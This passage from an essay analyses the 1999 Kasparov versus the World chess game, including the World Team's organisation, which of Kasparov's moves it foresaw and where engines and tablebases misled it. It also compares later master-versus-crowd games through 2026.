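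On move 58 the team voted without seeing a recommendation from Krush, its main adviser. According to Bean, who kept the team's archive, an email delay meant that Kasparov's move didn't reach her until after one in the morning, when she was asleep. She had school tests the next day. Her sponsor sent her recommendation at 12:20 p.m. Pacific time, about twenty minutes after voting normally opened. Microsoft said it didn't arrive until after four, when no one was available to update the site, although the voting page still carried a notice that it would appear shortly. Bacrot and Pähtz recommended a queen move that the forum had already found to be losing, and that move beat Krush's choice by 49% to 44%.

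Bean argues that Krush's move would have won the vote if Microsoft had posted her analysis. He is probably right, since the vote was close and her recommendation would have split the advisers two against two. The move wouldn't have saved the game against perfect play, because the position was already lost.

On move 59, forum members protested by voting to give away the queen, a move that got 66.27% of the vote. Microsoft deleted the votes, citing ballot stuffing, and Marko and Haworth concede that people had voted more than once. The angry members objected that Microsoft had previously denied stuffing was possible.

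Marko and Haworth blame most of the trouble on poor planning and communication. Microsoft had published no rules of play, arranged no substitutes for absent advisers and appointed no moderator for the forum. It also hadn't expected the game to last so long. Between moves 40 and 49, the organisers considered speeding it up by having the sides exchange sequences of conditional moves ("if you play this, we play that"). Krush threatened to withdraw, arguing that the team needed the time to reach agreement. Conditional moves would have been difficult for the team, but they would have left a written record of some of the replies it had prepared.

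### Kasparov's own team

Kasparov had help from his trainer Yury Dokhoian, the grandmaster Boris Alterman and several computers, although Microsoft's press release *Garry Kasparov Calls MSN World Challenge "One for the History Books"* (1999) quotes a company director who contrasted him with "the collective brain power of tens of thousands of people". By early September, after 37 moves, Kasparov's team had spent more than 100 hours on the game, or nearly three hours a move, and there were 25 moves to go.

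The World Team almost certainly spent much longer. Marko and Haworth write that many members analysed for several hours a day for weeks. If just ten people had averaged two hours a day, they would have put in nearly 1,500 hours by the same date.

Kasparov also read the forum. In an online chat after the game, he said he had done so and used it to his advantage. Before choosing a move, he could see which continuations the team had studied, which replies it intended to play and where its members disagreed. This made the team's coverage less useful, because he could look for moves the team had neglected. The team couldn't see his analysis. Its members could have kept theirs in private emails, as Krush did with some of hers, but then most of the forum couldn't have checked it.

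The game was therefore a contest between two teams with computers. Kasparov, the world's best player, made the decisions for a small private team, while the larger public team chose each move by vote.

### Who was Kasparov playing?

Kasparov told reporters in September that he sensed a very strong and aggressive player directing the World's moves. Krush thought he suspected her of being a front for a secret army of grandmasters. She replied that the St Petersburg school had been short-handed for much of the game, while Khalifman and Sakaev were playing in FIDE's world championship in Las Vegas, which Khalifman won. She wrote that "Irina Krush" was in some respects a pseudonym for the forum.

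Nielsen agrees with her. He sees the game as convincing evidence that large groups can solve creative problems far beyond the reach of any member, provided someone coordinates them. In his view, Krush's main contribution was to combine the best ideas of many people, including players much stronger than she was. Steven disagreed in the comments, arguing that the World played well because of Krush and Khalifman, and that the crowd only had to follow good advice while its silly votes cancelled out. Nielsen answered that he had never meant that all 5,000 voters mattered equally, only that many made small contributions and a fair number made significant ones.

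The history of the moves supports Nielsen on this point. Krush and Khalifman supplied the ideas for moves 10 and 18, but Speelman supplied move 15 and an anonymous forum member supplied move 26. Marko and Haworth also say that ideas from several unofficial analysts saved the team from losing before move 40. But Steven is right about the voters, most of whom added nothing to the analysis. The team that searched for moves had perhaps a few dozen active members, some of them grandmasters only 170 to 260 rating points below Kasparov, so its resistance is less surprising than the figure of 50,000 makes it seem.

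Nielsen goes further and calls the World Team arguably stronger than any player in history except Kasparov at his peak. A single game can't establish that, especially one the team lost. Kasparov gave more modest praise in September, saying the team was playing far better than one would expect of anyone below grandmaster level.

Steven thought the slow pace explained much of the resistance. Playing by email at about a move a day, he had found opponents rated 1,000 points below him surprisingly hard to beat. He guessed that at this pace two cooperating grandmasters rated about 2500 would be Kasparov's equals, and that three would be favourites. Against one such player in a normal tournament game, Kasparov's expected score would be 88%. If Steven is right, a partner and a day per move are together worth about 350 rating points. We can't tell from the 1999 game how much of that would come from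 the partner and how much from the extra time, because Krush didn't also play Kasparov alone at the same pace.

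## Which of Kasparov's moves the World Team foresaw

The 1999 game is one of the few that left evidence of what a team foresaw. Krush and Regan annotated every move, often mentioning what the analysts had expected and which replies they had ready. They wrote the account after the game, when it is easy to remember a lucky guess as a prediction. But Krush, Regan and Hodges write in its third part, *The Kasparov-World Queen Endgame*, that the account draws on Krush's diaries, email logs and databases. Some of Kasparov's messages to the advisers also confirm what the team had predicted.

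In chess notation, 35.Kh1 means that the king (K) moves to the square h1 on move 35. Q, R, B and N stand for queen, rook, bishop and knight. Pawn moves have no letter, and a plus sign means check. Three dots after the move number, as in 35...b3, mark a move by Black, the World Team.

### Expecting a move and having a reply

The table lists ten moves on which Kasparov had a real choice and the account gives some idea of what the team expected.

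| Kasparov's move | Did the team expect it? | Did it have a reply ready? | Krush and Regan's wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.Bb5+ | No, it expected 3.d4 | Yes, standard opening replies | "Something of a surprise" |
| 10.Nde2 | No, Krush had suggested 10.Nc2 | Yes | "I had something prepared in that variation" |
| 18.Qb3 | Yes | Yes, after its first plan failed | The first plan was "insufficient" |
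| 19.Bg5 | Considered, but underrated | Yes, in Khalifman's notes | "stronger than he had first suspected" |
| 21.h3 | Yes | Yes | "fairly well prepared for the likely response" |
| 25.Qf7 | Yes, though Krush feared 25.Be3 more | Apparently | "not unexpected" |
| 30.Qf5+ | Considered, alongside 30.Qf8 | Yes | "carefully prepared" for 30.Qf8 |
| 34.Bf4 | Barely considered | No | Not studied "in any great detail" |
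| 35.Kh1 | No | One paragraph | "a surprise waiting for us" |
| 38.h6 | No, it expected 38.Rd1 | Yes | 38.Rd1 was "greatly feared" |

The team expected only three of the ten moves but had a reply ready for about eight. This small sample is biased, because annotators are more likely to comment on a surprise than on a move that went as planned. Krush and Regan also don't say whether anyone foresaw Kasparov's 16.a4, which ruined the plan behind the team's previous move. Counting every move would make the team look better, since Kasparov had little choice on many of them. Nobody asked a player of Kasparov's strength to guess the same moves, so we can't calculate the predictability gap.

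Kasparov's third move was the first surprise, and it had little to do with playing strength. He usually chose 3.d4, but he had an upcoming match against Viswanathan Anand and apparently didn't want to reveal his preparation. He emailed the advisers to apologise for his "unattractive" move. The team couldn't have predicted it by studying the position more deeply.

Krush had posted that Kasparov might be heading for 10.Nc2, but he played 10.Nde2, joking that he had put his knight on the more traditional square and not the one Ms Krush expected. She had been hoping for 10.Nde2 and was well prepared for it, because she had spent over a week studying a new answer.

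A correct prediction gave the team more time. The team had always assumed in its debate about move 18 that Kasparov would play 18.Qb3, and Krush had a knight move in mind as the reply when she proposed the team's 16th move. The knight move proved inadequate, but the analysts had days to check Khalifman's alternative. If the work had started only when Kasparov moved, the advisers would have had 12 hours.

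The best evidence that the World Team foresaw any of Kasparov's moves is the message he sent with 21.h3, a quiet pawn move that protected his position against several tactical threats. He wrote that he had chosen it "as predicted by very smart experts". So he knew that the team expected the move and still thought it good enough to play.

The team often worried about a different move from the one Kasparov played. Before he played 25.Qf7, the Finnish master Antti Pihlajasalo had been posting alarming analysis of 25.Be3, and even after the game Krush wasn't sure the team could have answered it well. The analysts had also prepared deeply for 30.Qf8, including the pawn move that computers helped them find. Kasparov exchanged queens instead, entering an endgame that the analysts had also considered and were happy to play.

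Krush could sometimes use Kasparov's goals to predict what he wouldn't do. On move 28 he could have repeated the position and taken a draw. She thought he was unlikely to end a historic event so tamely, and he didn't. Yudkowsky similarly predicts outcomes from an agent's goals, but Krush also predicted that Kasparov would avoid a particular move.

### A king move into the corner

The team's biggest failure of prediction was 35.Kh1. By then the queens were off the board, and each side was trying to promote a pawn first. Kasparov had a rook, a bishop and two pawns, on g3 and h5. The team had a bishop, a knight and four pawns, the most dangerous on b4.

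The analysts had mostly studied 34.Kf2, which brings the king towards the centre. Kasparov instead played 34.Bf4, offering to exchange bishops. The team avoided the exchange by moving its bishop to d4, putting Kasparov's king on g1 in check.

Kasparov had five legal replies to the check. He could block with his bishop or rook, or move his king to g2, h2 or h1. The analysts concentrated on 35.Kg2. A king is less vulnerable once the queens are gone, so players normally bring it out to support their own pawns and stop the opponent's. The team feared that the king would walk from g2 to c2 or b1, stop the pawn on the b-file (the second column from the left) and free the rook to be used elsewhere.

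From that point of view, 35.Kh1 looks wrong because it puts the king in the corner, where it can neither help its own pawns nor stop Black's. *Kasparov Versus the World* calls the move "anti-intuitive" and explains what it achieves. This is clearest when we compare the three squares available to the king.

On g2, the king would block the rook that Kasparov wanted to be able to use from g1 to support his g-pawn, and the team's knight could capture the bishop on f4 with check. On h2, the king would avoid both problems, but the team's bishop could pin Kasparov's bishop on f4 against it. With the king on h1, the rook can use the g-file, the knight's capture isn't check, and the team's only remaining bishop can never attack the king because it moves on dark squares and h1 is light.

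These details could decide the race. Suppose the team plays the natural moves, pushing its b-pawn to b2 and sending its knight by way of b4 and d3 to capture the bishop on f4. Meanwhile, Kasparov advances his two pawns. Because his king is on h1 rather than g2, the capture isn't check, so he can ignore it and push a pawn to g7, one square from promotion. The team's king and bishop move to stop the pawn, but Kasparov's rook captures the knight and later moves to g1, behind the pawn, and Kasparov wins.

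Kasparov's move arrived on a Friday evening and made all but one paragraph of the team's preparation useless. Krush was so shocked that she wondered whether Microsoft had transmitted the move incorrectly.

That paragraph was in an email Regan had sent to Krush's trainer Ron Henley the day before. Felecan, one of the official advisers, had suggested that Kasparov might answer the check with 35.Kh2, to avoid further checks and leave the g-file open for the rook. Regan took up the idea but put the king on h1 instead. He then showed, briefly and correctly, that after 35...b3 36.g4 the natural 36...b2 would lose by force. Krush thought this was the most valuable part of the email.

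Felecan saw why the king might avoid g2, and Regan found the right square and the danger that came with it, much as in the two-stage puzzles in Lorge and Solomon's model. Regan sent his contribution privately, so Kasparov couldn't have read it on the public forum.

The team missed 35.Kh1 even though Kasparov had only five legal replies, few enough to give each some attention. It had barely studied 34.Bf4, so it had little time, and it spent most of that time on the king move that looked most natural. Shannon saw this risk in selective search.

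### How the team held on

Krush, Henley and two SmartChess analysts, Hodges and David Koval, worked through the night, starting from Regan's email. They decided that 35...b3 was still playable. After 36.g4 they had to avoid the pawn move that Regan had refuted, and that move nearly won the vote.

The team played 36...Kd5 instead, and after 37.g5 it moved a pawn one square with 37...e6. This cleared e7 so the knight could come back to stop Kasparov's pawns. Moving the pawn two squares with 37...e5 would also have cleared e7, but it would have blocked the bishop's diagonal to h8, where Kasparov aimed to promote a pawn. 37...e5 also attracted many votes, and it would have lost.

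After 38.h6, the World Team moved its knight to e7 as planned. Over the next twelve moves, the two sides exchanged most of their remaining pieces, and each promoted a pawn to a queen. The endgame they reached on move 50 was a draw with correct play. The team had not foreseen 35.Kh1, but it still held its position because it found good enough replies after seeing the move.

The team may have needed Kasparov's help, though. Its analysts had expected 38.Rd1, which prepares to exchange the team's best piece, its bishop. Several times they concluded that the position was lost. Pihlajasalo posted a summary headed "bad news" in which White won in every line. Within a few hours, several members had posted the same unlikely-looking knight move, on move 44 of the analysis, that seemed to save the game.

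Amann, Regan and Koval returned to the analysis in the summer after the game and concluded in *Is 38. Rd1 a Win?* (2000) that 38.Rd1 does appear to win. The win depends on a position at move 50 in which neither side would want to move, and it would have been the team's turn. If they are right, the team's 35...b3 and Kasparov's 38.h6 were both mistakes. Kasparov said after the game that 35...Ne5 would have drawn, but the team had hardly looked at it.

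In that case, the team mispredicted move 38 because it expected a better move than the one Kasparov played. A weaker side can therefore identify the strongest move and still fail to predict what the stronger side will play, since the stronger side also makes mistakes. Yudkowsky's argument assumes an opponent who reliably chooses better moves, and Kasparov wasn't better than a large group of analysts on every move.

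The preparation for 38.Rd1 may have stopped Kasparov from playing it. He said he had intended to, but over dinner he thought of a reply he couldn't refute. Amann and colleagues report a popular theory that he got the reply from the team's public analysis. Nobody has identified the reply, so this is speculation. But it suggests how preparing for a move could help a team even if the move is never played, since an opponent who knows there is a good reply may choose something else.

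### What Kasparov failed to foresee

The team surprised Kasparov too. Its tenth move, with the queen, was new, so he couldn't have studied it in earlier games. Daniel King, the moderator, said afterwards that Kasparov had underestimated the move and felt he was fighting for a draw. Krush thought this exaggerated the danger, because she believed White never stood worse.

On move 18, Kasparov's queen was attacking two pawns. The obvious replies were to defend the more important pawn or counterattack with the knight. The team instead played 18...f5, which moved the more important pawn out of danger and let Kasparov take the other. Khalifman had written, "If there is something wrong with this, there is something wrong with me." Krush and Regan say the move surprised Kasparov, but they don't quote him saying so.

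The evidence for 37...e6 is better. Kasparov indicated that he had overlooked how much this pawn move helped the team's defence, and he switched to what he called his "reserve" line, beginning with 38.h6.

These moves show that a player can be surprised without being the weaker one. They also illustrate the advantage of having many people look for ideas. Krush found the first of the three and Khalifman the second, so one player trying to predict the team had to anticipate both. We can't compare how well each side predicted the other, because no similar account records Kasparov's expectations move by move.

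### Where the engines failed

After move 50 Kasparov had a king, a queen and a pawn on g5. The team had a king, a queen and two pawns, on b7 and d6. Kasparov's pawn was much closer to promotion, so the team's main hope was to keep checking his king and give him no time to advance the pawn.

The analysts were well prepared at first. During September they had concluded that moving the king to a1 would draw against 51.Qh7, and Krush considered offering Kasparov a draw with that move. After 52.Kf6+, they took about 36 hours to establish that 52...Kc1 also held the draw. The voters chose other moves both times.

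Engines of the time were unreliable in this kind of position. A queen can give so many checks that the number of lines to search grows quickly while nothing seems to change. A win could also be much further ahead than the engine searched. Regan later found a position in a related endgame where the only winning move took 95 moves to give checkmate, too far ahead for an engine that searched 11 moves for each side to see.

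In December 1999, Peter Karrer, a Swiss member of the World Team, tested the engine Crafty on a position from the analysis of move 58 in which one quiet king move would save Black. Crafty first suggested a check and took 50 seconds to find a problem with it. 22 minutes later it suggested another check, which was also bad. Karrer gave up waiting, guessed that Crafty would take days or weeks to consider the king move, and wrote to Regan that it had "no clue".

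He then played the king move for Crafty. After 80 minutes and about 2.5 billion positions, Crafty still evaluated White as ahead by the equivalent of 5.6 pawns. The move lets White get a second queen, which normally wins easily, but Black's last pawn is far enough advanced to save the game. Regan's own program had made the same mistake after examining four billion positions. More computing time helped little because the engine kept stopping its search too early and misjudging the positions where it stopped.

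### The missing tablebase

Tablebases don't have this problem, because their makers work backwards from finished games instead of searching forward. But in 1999 they covered only positions with a few pieces. This position had seven, counting the kings. If the team lost both its pawns, five would remain, and a five-piece tablebase showed that the resulting endgame was usually a draw.

Giving its pawns away was risky for the team because it would probably lose them one at a time, and a single remaining pawn can be worse than none. That pawn may block the team's queen from giving a check or shelter Kasparov's king. Some positions were drawn with both of the team's pawns on the board, lost with one and drawn again with neither. The team had no tablebase for positions in which it had one pawn left.

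On move 54 the World Team gave up its b-pawn with 54...b4. It wanted to free its queen for checks and, if necessary, give up the other pawn later to reach the known draw. The same sacrifice had worked in the analysis of 52...Kc1, but now the team's king was on a1, on the same diagonal as d4. After taking the pawn, Kasparov could therefore move his queen to d4 with check on move 57, which would not have been check with the king on c1. Krush and colleagues found that this was his only winning move.

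The team's preparation contributed to the mistake. Krush, Regan and Hodges explain in *Move 54* that the analysts had most feared 54.Qf2. They had worked out that 54...Qd5 would lose quickly against it, and they were nervous about 54...Qd3. They were relieved when Kasparov played 54.Qf4 instead. The analysts checked that their quick refutation of the pawn sacrifice no longer applied, but they didn't check thoroughly whether 54...Qd5 had become good.

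The World Team had studied both of Kasparov's likely moves, and its prepared answer to the one he played would have drawn, but it confused the two answers. Krush and colleagues compare the error to what the Russian grandmaster Nikolai Krogius called a "retained image", where a player goes on seeing a feature of an earlier position after it has changed. Even in December, when they were writing up their analysis, they remembered forum posts titled "Another Qd5 loss" as being about the move Kasparov had played, though the posts were about the one they had feared.

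Regan's strategy guide, written before the endgame began, was also only partly right. It correctly advised the team to advance its pawns, but it preferred the d-pawn, while later analysis favoured the b-pawn. It also recommended keeping the king near the "safe corner" at a1, where the king was dangerously exposed in the game. These general principles were sensible, but the result depended on details that required exact calculation.

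### Verdicts after the game

Karrer filled much of the gap with tables for six pieces, in which the team has only one pawn left. Regan (1999), in *Garry Kasparov vs. the Rest of the World*, dates their completion to November 20, 1999. The World Team had resigned on October 22, so it couldn't have used them during the game. The tables that specialists supplied during the game were different ones, for two queens on each side. On November 22 Karrer emailed the others that 54...b4 loses. His files were too large to send over the internet, so he mailed them on CDs from Switzerland to Alabama, where a chess club put them online.

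The tables also settled whether 58...Qf5, the move Krush recommended in her late email, would have drawn. Before the game ended, Kasparov had announced that he was winning even against that move. He and Alterman then published an analysis to prove it. On November 7 Regan showed that their winning method didn't work and claimed that the position was a draw. Karrer's tables confirmed every part of Regan's refutation but also showed two other ways for White to win, so Kasparov was right about the result.

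Karrer's tables still did not cover the two-pawn positions, so the World Team's analysts continued to study them by hand, using the tables whenever a pawn left the board. Krush and colleagues warned that this part of their work was "human and fallible". Regan argues in *53. Qe4! Would Have Won More Quickly for Kasparov* that the team's 52nd move had already given Kasparov a win. *Move 54* likewise concluded that 54.Qf2 won, and found a win against 54...Qd3.

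Complete seven-piece tablebases, which became available in 2012, have overturned several of these verdicts.

| Move | Analysts' verdict in 1999–2000 | Seven-piece tablebases |
|---|---|---|
| 52...Kb2 (played) | Loses to 53.Qe4 | Draws |
| 54.Qf2 (not played) | Wins for Kasparov, later revised to a draw | Draws |
| 54...Qd3 (not played) | Loses, later revised to a draw | Draws |
| 54...Qd5 (not played) | Draws | Draws |
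| 54...b4 (played) | Loses | Loses |
| 58...Qf5 (not played) | Draws, revised to a loss within about two weeks | Loses |

The verdicts from Karrer's tables have not been overturned. Three of the four verdicts that depended on human analysis of seven-piece positions were wrong at first, and the analysts corrected two of those themselves. According to the front page of *Kasparov Versus the World*, a reader named Helio Cardoso found a queen check in the corner that Regan had overlooked. Regan called the miss "a simple oversight".

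The tablebases also slightly reduce the engines' share of the blame for the loss. Krush had blamed the 52nd move partly on computers, because several programs preferred it to her choice. That move made the defence harder, but the position was still drawn. The losing move was 54...b4, which the team chose through human reasoning and an analogy with a similar position.

The World Team's position was already lost by move 58, so the late email only deprived the team of a chance to make Kasparov's task harder with 58...Qf5. The win after that move was difficult enough that Kasparov and Alterman got it wrong in their published analysis, so Kasparov might have missed it during the game.

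## Other games of one master against many

Masters played against teams long before the internet. The most famous consultation game took place at the Paris opera in 1858, when the American Paul Morphy, aged 21, played White against the Duke of Brunswick and Count Isouard. Morphy won in 17 moves. On move 16 he gave up his queen with a check that left the allies only one legal reply, then checkmated them with his rook.

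Consulting couldn't help the Duke and the Count much, because both were amateurs and neither was likely to see such an attack coming. If each had a 2% chance of finding the right defence at a critical moment, together they had about a 4% chance. In Paris that same year, Morphy also beat a stronger team made up of Pierre de Saint-Amant, once the leading player in France, and a partner.

Masters of the period often gave weaker opponents a handicap, such as starting without one of their own knights. Morphy gave the Duke and the Count no handicap, which may mean that players thought playing with a partner made up for some of the difference in skill.

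Some modern estimates of what a team adds are much higher. In *World Champ Draws Match vs World!*, Rensch suggested from earlier results that Chess.com's voters played at an average strength above 2650, well into the grandmaster range. He was reporting on a game that Viswanathan Anand, then world champion, had just drawn against more than 5,000 of them. But Anand was playing 19 other opponents at the same time, and he repeated moves near the end of a session of almost four hours.

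### Crowds on the internet

Karpov's game in August 1996 was the first open internet match of this kind. RFE/RL's *Russia* (1996) reports that about 250 people voted on each move. They had ten minutes to send in suggestions, and a computer played the most popular one. The crowd resigned after four and a half hours.

To explain the crowd's poor play, Polhill (1996) guessed in *Chess*, a joking column in The Independent, that the strong voters had split between two good moves on move 5, which let the weaker voters' "insipid" choice win. He gave no vote counts, but this can happen. If two good moves get 30% each and a mediocre one gets 40%, the mediocre one wins even though 60% of voters chose a good move.

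The table lists the main games since then, leaving out Kasparov's in 1999 and Anand's draw while playing 20 boards.

| Year | Master | Opponents | The team's advice and time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Karpov (Black) | About 250 voters a move | Ten minutes a move | Karpov won in 32 moves |
| 2002 | Carlsen, aged 11 | Norwegian newspaper readers | Online vote | Draw in 31 |
| 2010 | Carlsen (White) | Thousands of voters | Three grandmasters; two and a half minutes a move | Carlsen won in 44 |
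| 2014 | Carlsen | Norwegian television audience | Prime-time broadcast | Carlsen won in 34 |
| 2024 | Anand (White) | 68,969 players | Four coaches, none a grandmaster; about a day a move | Anand won in 24 |
| 2024 | Niemann | 106,638 players | Moves suggested by AI; 30 seconds a move | Niemann won |
| 2025 | Carlsen (White) | 143,000 players | Five coaches, one a grandmaster; 24 hours a move | Draw in 32 |
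| 2025 | Rozman (Black) | 225,054 players | Two coaches, neither a grandmaster; about a day a move | Rozman won in 41 |
| 2026 | Polgar (White) | 77,000 players | Coached by a national master; about a day a move | Polgar won in 27 |

The masters won seven of the nine games, and Magnus Carlsen, the Norwegian who has been the world's top-rated player since 2011, played both of the draws. Carlsen was a child during the first draw, two years away from the grandmaster title, so that game isn't evidence about much stronger players. The newspaper Nettavisen collected just over 20,000 votes during the game, or roughly 650 a move, according to TarjeiJS in *Magnus Vs. The World Hits 100,000 Participants, Breaks All-Time Record*.

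Bigger crowds didn't do better. The largest crowd lost to Levy Rozman, a popular chess streamer and the only adult in the table who isn't a grandmaster.

Anand's win in 2024 shows how a master can lead a crowd towards a natural mistake. On move 14 the voters took a pawn with their queen. In a column titled *End of The World*, the English grandmaster Luke McShane (2024) explains that the capture was appealing because it also protected another pawn and attacked a third, but he calls it superficial. Anand brought his queen to the kingside and checkmated the crowd ten moves later. McShane recommends two other moves for the crowd, neither of which wins anything immediately. He also praises Anand for choosing a murky opening in which the crowd had many chances to go wrong.

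The crowd had one success in that game. Green notes in *Anand Dominates World In Historic Game* that the crowd played the first new move of the opening, as the World Team had in 1999, and that the move was good. He adds that Anand had studied Kasparov's experience beforehand.

### Three grandmasters with a minute to think

In the 2010 game the crowd had much stronger advisers than in any of the other games. Hikaru Nakamura, Judit Polgar and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave each proposed a move, and the public chose among their proposals. When all three agreed, the organisers played the move without a vote, according to Marianas Variety's *64*. The drawback was the fast pace, with one minute a move for Carlsen, another minute for the advisers and 90 seconds for the voters, according to the preview in The Week in Chess, *Raw World Chess Challenge 2010 (Start Time)* (2010).

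The team was in serious trouble by about move 12. The public had chosen Nakamura's 10...Bg4, and he wanted to follow it with a queen move that kept the centre closed. Polgar and Vachier-Lagrave preferred to exchange pawns, and the public agreed with them. In *"Mag-Town" Takes World To "Ouch-Town"!*, Rensch thought 10...Bg4 might have been reasonable if the team had followed it with Nakamura's queen move. Nakamura and Carlsen both called the exchange a mistake afterwards, in comments collected in The Week in Chess's *Magnus Carlsen wins the RAW World Chess Challenge*.

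Lorge and Solomon's groups did well when different members solved different stages of a puzzle. In Carlsen's game against the World, the crowd started with one adviser's plan and continued with another's, and the two didn't fit together. *Carlsen beats The World* (Doggers, 2010) reports that Polgar compared it to "cooking with too many chefs". With a day for each move, the advisers could have debated which plan to follow.

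The public had a second chance on move 30, when each adviser proposed a different move, but it chose badly again. The voters picked Nakamura's bishop retreat, although an engine rated Polgar's suggestion highest. Carlsen was relieved because he had been slightly worried about Vachier-Lagrave's.

That second chance came from a move that even Kasparov, who had trained Carlsen and was commentating on the game, failed to predict. Kasparov expected 28.g4, with an easy win. ChessBase's *Magnus pounds the World in RAW Chess Challenge* describes his dismay when Carlsen used extra time and then played the wild 28.Nb6. Carlsen admitted that 28.g4 was more or less winning but said he wanted to finish in style. So someone of equal strength can mispredict a player for reasons unrelated to skill.

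Carlsen's victory may not have required the best player in the world. Vachier-Lagrave told David Pruess, who helped run the event, that under these conditions he could easily have beaten the crowd himself, even with Black.

### Carlsen's draw with 143,000 players

Chess.com predicted that Carlsen would win the 2025 game by a wide margin, according to the Taipei Times (2025). He had White and was rated 2837. The game was Chess960, so neither side could rely on memorised openings. Each side had 24 hours per move, according to Michigan Public's *Team World manages a draw in marathon chess showdown*. The crowd chose its moves by vote, with advice from the Dutch grandmaster Benjamin Bok and four other coaches.

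TarjeiJS reports in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players In Largest-Ever Online Chess* that more than 143,000 people had joined by the end, and that they cast 508,000 votes and wrote over 30,000 forum comments. This averages about 16,000 votes a move, but only three or four votes per player over the whole game. As in 1999, most of the people who joined did very little.

The crowd nearly lost a piece on move 5. Carlsen had a knight on d4, and 35% of voters wanted to attack it with 5...Bc5, which would also have threatened the queen behind it. But the knight could have captured on c6 with check, and the queen could then have taken the bishop. The bishop move led the early voting, but after what one coach called a "massive team discussion effort", a knight exchange beat it by 700 votes.

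That coach was Dane Mattson, an American master who writes on Chess.com as Fischwitsch. *Magnus Vs. The World Update*, which he wrote during the game, describes a long struggle over a single pawn move, ...c5. Many voters liked it because it attacked Carlsen's queen. The coaches opposed it because it permanently weakened the team's pawns. On move 8 it lost by just over 600 votes. Mattson encouraged people to agree first on which moves the team must avoid, and members spread the message with memes as well as analysis, but ...c5 won the vote on move 12.

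Mattson called it a tragic mistake, and 1% of voters then chose to resign. Carlsen was pleased too at first. He had expected the team to prevent his plan to advance his a-pawn, and he still thought he was slightly better. But he had missed a later idea for Black, 15...d5 followed by a bishop move to b5, which he said "kind of equalized on the spot".

Neither side seems to have foreseen what made 12...c5 playable. The coaches thought the move was bad, Carlsen overlooked the follow-up, and the voters mostly wanted to attack the queen. The voters overruled the coaches and were lucky that a good continuation existed, though they still had to find it three moves later.

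Mattson says the setback made the team better organised. While they waited for Carlsen's 14th move, active members listed the moves they thought he was likely to play and agreed on a reply to each. They did this partly to influence the vote. Other voters tended to join whichever move was ahead early, so the active members wanted to have a good reply ready to support as soon as Carlsen moved.

They also agreed that if Carlsen played a move that wasn't on the list, they would fall back on developing their bishop with 14...Bc6 unless they saw an obvious reason not to. Carlsen played 14.b3, which wasn't on the list, and the team replied with 14...Bc6, a reasonable move they already had ready. Like the beginner's rule about keeping the king near the corner, this fallback didn't depend on guessing the next move. A fallback is riskier in a full game, where a surprising move may be one that refutes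 it.

Carlsen kept exchanging pieces, and Mattson expected a long endgame in which Carlsen would slowly increase the pressure. Then Carlsen captured a pawn on g7, which released the pressure, and Mattson was relieved. The crowd forced a draw by repetition in a queen endgame on 20 May, after more than six weeks. Carlsen said his opponents hadn't given him "a single chance" after the opening.

### Whether the crowds used engines

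Chess.com's general rules forbid players to use engines during a game. But TarjeiJS's report on the 2025 game doesn't mention an engine ban or any checks on voters, and a ban would have been hard to enforce. A site can compare a suspected cheat's moves with an engine's over many games, but someone who votes three or four times gives it very little to compare. It also can't see what forum members run on their own computers.

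Most voters probably weren't using engines. Any engine would have shown within a second that 5...Bc5 loses a piece, yet more than a third of voters chose it. The coaches despaired over 12...c5, so they probably weren't checking their advice with an engine either. But a few dozen forum members with engines could have influenced the discussion, so the draw doesn't show what people can do without machines.

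Before Anand's game, Green (2024) argued in *Before Vishy Vs. The World, There Was Kasparov Vs. The World* that engines would matter less than people might expect. He thought they would mainly prevent simple blunders, which he expected to be rare with so many people and so much time. Where an engine scored several moves about equally, someone would still have to choose one and persuade thousands of others. He was right that persuasion would be difficult but too optimistic about blunders. If the whole crowd had followed an engine, it would have made a large difference in nearly every one of these games.

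Hans Niemann, an American grandmaster, played against a crowd as part of a technology conference in Lisbon in November 2024. The crowd voted on moves that an AI system suggested at grandmaster, advanced and amateur level. World Chess, one of the organisers, says that voters had 30 seconds to choose. *Hans Niemann vs You* (2024) records that Niemann won. The game was a poor test of machine help, because the system was designed to offer weaker moves alongside the good ones and the crowd had no time to discuss them.

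Teams on the website Chessgames.com have done much better. They played correspondence masters at a slow pace, with both sides allowed to use engines, and beat Arno Nickel and Gert Jan Timmerman before losing to Mikhail Umansky, a former world correspondence champion. These wins show that voting needn't ruin a team's play when its members are committed and can check their ideas. Since the masters had engines too, the wins don't show that a crowd with an engine can overcome a stronger player who also has one.

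### How little one draw proves

The 2025 draw does not show that the crowd was as strong as Carlsen. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a crowd that is Carlsen's equal would draw 60% of its games with him, win 20% and lose 20%. A much weaker crowd would draw 20% and lose 80%, giving it an expected score of 10%, which corresponds to a rating gap of about 380 points. A draw is then three times as likely if the crowd is Carlsen's equal. Someone who gave equality a 10% chance before the game should raise that to 25% afterwards, so it is still more likely that the crowd is much weaker.

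With the same numbers, a loss is four times as likely for a weaker crowd as for an equal one, so after one draw and one loss the chance of equality would be about 8%, slightly lower than at the start.

Craig Clawitter, an American master who voted in the 2025 game, told NPR that such matches would probably keep ending in draws, or that the crowd might start winning, because people everywhere were getting better at chess. Chess.com's next two crowds both lost to players weaker than Carlsen.

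Rozman is an international master, a title one step below grandmaster that requires a rating of 2400. A crowd as strong as Carlsen would be expected to score about 93% against someone with that rating. TarjeiJS reports in *GothamChess Checkmates 225,000 Players In Largest-Ever Online Chess Game* that this crowd again wanted to push a pawn to c5. It narrowly voted the push down on move 16 and played it on move 17, which gave Rozman's knight an excellent square. Mattson, who was coaching again, called it the same error as in the Carlsen game. This time the voters had no hidden resource to save them. They recovered somewhat with a creative pawn move that won the vote by 17, then fell into a trap on move 21. Mattson complained that the discussion had stopped influencing the majority.

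Polgar's game in February 2026 was even more one-sided. The strongest female player ever, she had retired more than a decade earlier and was travelling to India on holiday during the game. She had a clear advantage after seven moves. The crowd gave up the centre in an opening she had played for decades, and its pawn advance on move 14 allowed a winning knight sacrifice. She said afterwards that the crowd's strength was hard to rate, because players rated anywhere from 400 to 2100 or higher could make that opening mistake. In *Judit Polgar Crushes The World, Checkmates 77,000 Players In 27 Moves*, TarjeiJS quotes her as saying that one mistake can lose the game.

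These crowds were different from the one that played Carlsen in 2025, so their losses don't prove that the 2025 crowd was weak. But the losses make it more likely that the 2025 crowd had an unusually good game than that internet crowds had caught up with him.

### What else differed between the games

Colour probably explains little about these results. White has a small advantage from moving first, but Karpov and Rozman both gave their crowds White and still won. The 2025 crowd did well to draw with Black.

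The opening may matter more. Anand and Polgar both won quickly from openings they knew far better than the voters did, and Carlsen didn't have that advantage in Chess960. The crowd couldn't look up standard moves either, and nearly lost a piece on move 5, so the format may have hurt both sides.

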